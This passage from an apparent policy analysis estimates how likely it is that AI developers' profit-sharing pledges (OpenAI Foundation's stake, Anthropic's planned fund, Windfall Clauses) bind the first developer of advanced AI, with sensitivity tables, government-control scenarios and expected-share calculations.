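In the short race, a pledge from Google would add more than any other missing pledge. It would raise the probability that a pledge binds the winner from 41% to 55%, while pledges from every Chinese developer would raise it only to 47%. In the long race, the Chinese developers' pledges would together add more than Google's, but getting them would mean persuading several companies instead of one. If four Chinese developers had equal chances of winning, each pledge would add 3.5 points.

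Two of the assumptions for the short race are disputable. The 9% for Chinese developers is lower than the digital minds survey might suggest, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The 58% for OpenAI and Anthropic is higher than any of the forecasts above because it reflects their record on Epoch AI's index, which Google has not led since December 2025. If the forecasters are right to give Google's chips and data more weight than that record, 41% is too high, and about 30% to 35% would be better.

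Coverage also depends on what counts as a commitment. If only a binding windfall contract counts, every *b* is zero until a developer signs one. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen by January 2025. The 121 who answered gave it a 1% chance, and no company signed. On another Metaculus question, 41 forecasters give a 1% chance that a Windfall Clause will have been activated within five years of AGI.

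Under the loose standard, Musk's and Zuckerberg's personal promises also count. If xAI and Meta account for all of the 8% assigned to other American firms, coverage in the short race rises to 46%. That figure is still based on a 70% chance that each promise lasts, which is generous for promises that nobody can enforce.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the short race. When one actor's chance of being first changes, the other actors' chances change in proportion. The ranges are judgments about how far each input could reasonably move.

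| Input | Range | Coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pledge lasts | 40% to 95% | 23% to 55% | 32 points |
| Whether Anthropic's planned fund counts | No or yes | 21% or 41% | 20 points |
| Whether Google makes a pledge | No or yes | 41% or 55% | 14 points |
| Google's chance of being first | 10% to 35% | 46% to 33% | 13 points |
| A state's chance of being in control | 1% to 30% | 42% to 30% | 12 points |
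| Chinese developers' chance of being first | 3% to 25% | 43% to 33% | 10 points |

The durability of the pledges affects the result most, partly because its range is so wide. Making OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges 95% likely to last would add 14.5 points of coverage, slightly more than a new pledge from Google would. Per percentage point, though, shifting the chance of winning from Google to OpenAI adds 0.7 points of coverage, compared with 0.58 for durability. There is little history from which to estimate durability, and it isn't encouraging. OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, and xAI gave up its benefit status the year after adopting it.

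A pledge must be more durable to have the same 70% chance of surviving a longer race. A pledge with a 70% chance of lasting two years has about an 84% chance of surviving each year. At that rate, it has only a 17% chance of lasting ten years, and coverage in the long race falls from 28% to 7%. The 28% therefore applies only to pledges that are much harder to undo, with about a 3.5% chance of failing each year. An independent charity's shareholding might be that durable, but a fund that its donor owns probably isn't.

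### When winning changes the pledge

A company may be more likely to abandon its pledge if it wins, as the race model of Bova and colleagues suggests. If so, an estimate based on how often pledges last in general would overstate the probability that a pledge binds the winner.

Suppose OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges each have a 70% chance of lasting on average, but only a 50% chance if the company that made the pledge wins. (To average 70%, each would have to last about 78% of the time when its maker loses.) Coverage in the short race is then 58% × 50%, or 29%, instead of the 41% it would be if winning made no difference. The pledges that last mostly belong to companies with no windfall to share, so a clause that stops a company from leaving once it is ahead matters more than its effect on the average would suggest.

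Signing could also affect who wins, for example by putting off investors, but that would rarely be a reason to discourage a new pledge. Even if signing halved Google's 20% chance of winning, and all of the lost chance went to developers without a pledge, coverage would still rise by seven percentage points. The loss would matter more if it also scared OpenAI or Anthropic into dropping their own commitments.

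### Counting governments only once

Government control is the easiest input to get wrong, because a project can be "government-led" while a private company still owns the technology and earns the profits.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, assuming an American developer builds it by 2035. For a project to count, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and had to obtain the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

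Metaculus users give much lower figures. Ninety-seven of them gave an 11% chance that the first AGI will come from a government project. An older question about nationalised organisations, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...*, had a 12% forecast from 69 people.

Most of the workshop's 34% covers cases in which a company's pledge would still be in force, so using the whole figure as the chance that a state is in control would be a mistake.

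| Route to a government-led project | Workshop's estimate | Is a company's pledge still likely to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of developers | 14% | Yes, to members that have one |
| One private contractor | 9% | Yes, if the contractor has one |
| Government laboratory | 4% | No |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | Probably not in any useful way |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | Yes, if the company has one |

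Only the government laboratory and nationalisation, which together come to 8%, clearly belong in the formula's row for states. If an American system comes first, and OpenAI and Anthropic have the same share of the private developers' chances as in the short race, coverage is 31% when the whole 34% is assigned to the state and 43% when only 8% is. Limits on sales could reduce what a contractor's pledge pays, but the pledge would still bind.

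The formula can also count a takeover twice, once as a win for the state and again as a reason why a company's pledge might fail. Because states have a separate row, *b* must exclude takeovers. If an estimate of 70% for *b* already allows for a 5% chance of a takeover, the correct figure is 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, and coverage would be 43%. Double counting causes a small error when takeovers are unlikely, but a serious one if their chance is 20% or more.

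### If several developers share the prize

When two or more developers succeed within weeks of each other, which one was first has little effect on what the public receives, so it is better to replace each *p* with the developer's expected share of the gains.

Suppose OpenAI and Google each earn 40% of the gains and DeepSeek earns 20%. If OpenAI's pledge has a 70% chance of lasting and the others have made no pledge, coverage is 28%. Treating OpenAI as the sole winner would give 70%, and treating Google that way would give zero. The same method works when one company invents the technology and others make most of the money from it. When companies split the gains, 28% coverage means that pledges apply, on average, to 28% of the gains, not that there is a 28% chance that the winner has promised to share.

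### How much the winner would share

Coverage measures only how often a pledge binds. Promises of 5% and 26% count equally, and so would a promise of one share in a million. Multiplying each term of the formula by the fraction that the actor has promised gives an estimate of how much the public can expect.

Anthropic's planned fund would hold 5% of the company. Given a 28% chance that Anthropic wins and a 70% chance that the pledge lasts, the fund's expected share of the winner's equity is 0.05 × 0.28 × 0.70, or about 1%. For the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, given a 30% chance that OpenAI wins and the same 70% chance that the pledge lasts, the expected share is 0.26 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 5.5%. The table adds up the claims on a winner that earns $3 trillion a year before tax, like the firm in the earlier examples.

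| Outcome in the short race | Probability | Public's share of the winner | Claim on yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wins and its pledge lasts | 21.0% | 26% | $780 billion |
| Anthropic wins and its pledge lasts | 19.6% | 5% | $150 billion |
| No pledge binds the winner | 59.4% | 0% | $0 |
| **Expected value** | | **6.4%** | **$193 billion** |

Anthropic accounts for nearly half of the coverage but less than a sixth of the expected sharing. The estimate of expected sharing also treats the shares as if they already belonged to the public, although neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's fund has to pay out its part of the profits each year.

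Possible improvements rank differently by expected share than by coverage. If Google set aside 5% of its shares, coverage would rise by 14 points but the expected share by only 0.7 points. If Anthropic raised its fund from 5% to 20%, coverage would not change, but the expected share would rise by 2.9 points.

The coverage figure also does not reflect dilution. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to a fifth of those it already had, the Foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to about 22%. The expected share would fall from 6.4% to 5.5%, but coverage would stay at 41%.

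A Windfall Clause would do about as well as the existing promises if enough companies signed it. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it instead of any other pledge, and each commitment again had a 70% chance of lasting. The clause takes about 12.4% of a $3 trillion profit, so the expected payment would be 6.7% of the winner's profit. The expected payment would rise to 9.9% on a $12 trillion profit, because the clause's rates rise with profits.

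Neither measure is enough by itself. On the logarithmic scale from the example of the two great powers, going from 1% to 5% of the gains is worth as much as going from 5% to 25%. Someone who values money this way should prefer modest pledges from every likely winner to a very large pledge from one company, even if the expected amounts are equal. Someone who cares only about the total should look at the expected share.

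### The charge of false precision

Multiplying such uncertain numbers together may not be justified, because forecasts about AI have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median expert forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116.

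Experts have also misjudged the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 about a hard coding test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. (The set had only 15 problems, so that was five correct answers.)

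Discussion doesn't reliably help either. At the workshop on government projects, participants spent three hours arguing and looking at historical data, but their final estimates were close to their first ones.

The objection is right that nobody can distinguish a coverage probability of 41% from one of 36%. The tables include decimals only so that readers can check the sums. If OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined 40% to 58% chance of winning, and their pledges have a 40% to 90% chance of lasting, the coverage probability could be between 16% and 52%.

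But avoiding numbers would not remove the uncertainty. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* defends numerical forecasts on the grounds that people attach very different probabilities to words like "plausible" and "likely". Anyone who says the winner will "probably" have made a pledge is also relying on a view about who will win and which promises will last. With the formula, readers can see which of these two views a critic disputes and replace it.

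Some of the results also hold across a wide range of inputs. In the short race, a pledge from Google adds more than a pledge from any other uncommitted company, as long as Google is the most likely of them to win and its pledge is no more fragile than theirs. And coverage can't exceed the committed developers' combined chance of being first. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were certain to keep their promises, the winner would have made no promise in 42% of short races and 60% of long ones, unless another developer or a government made a pledge in time.
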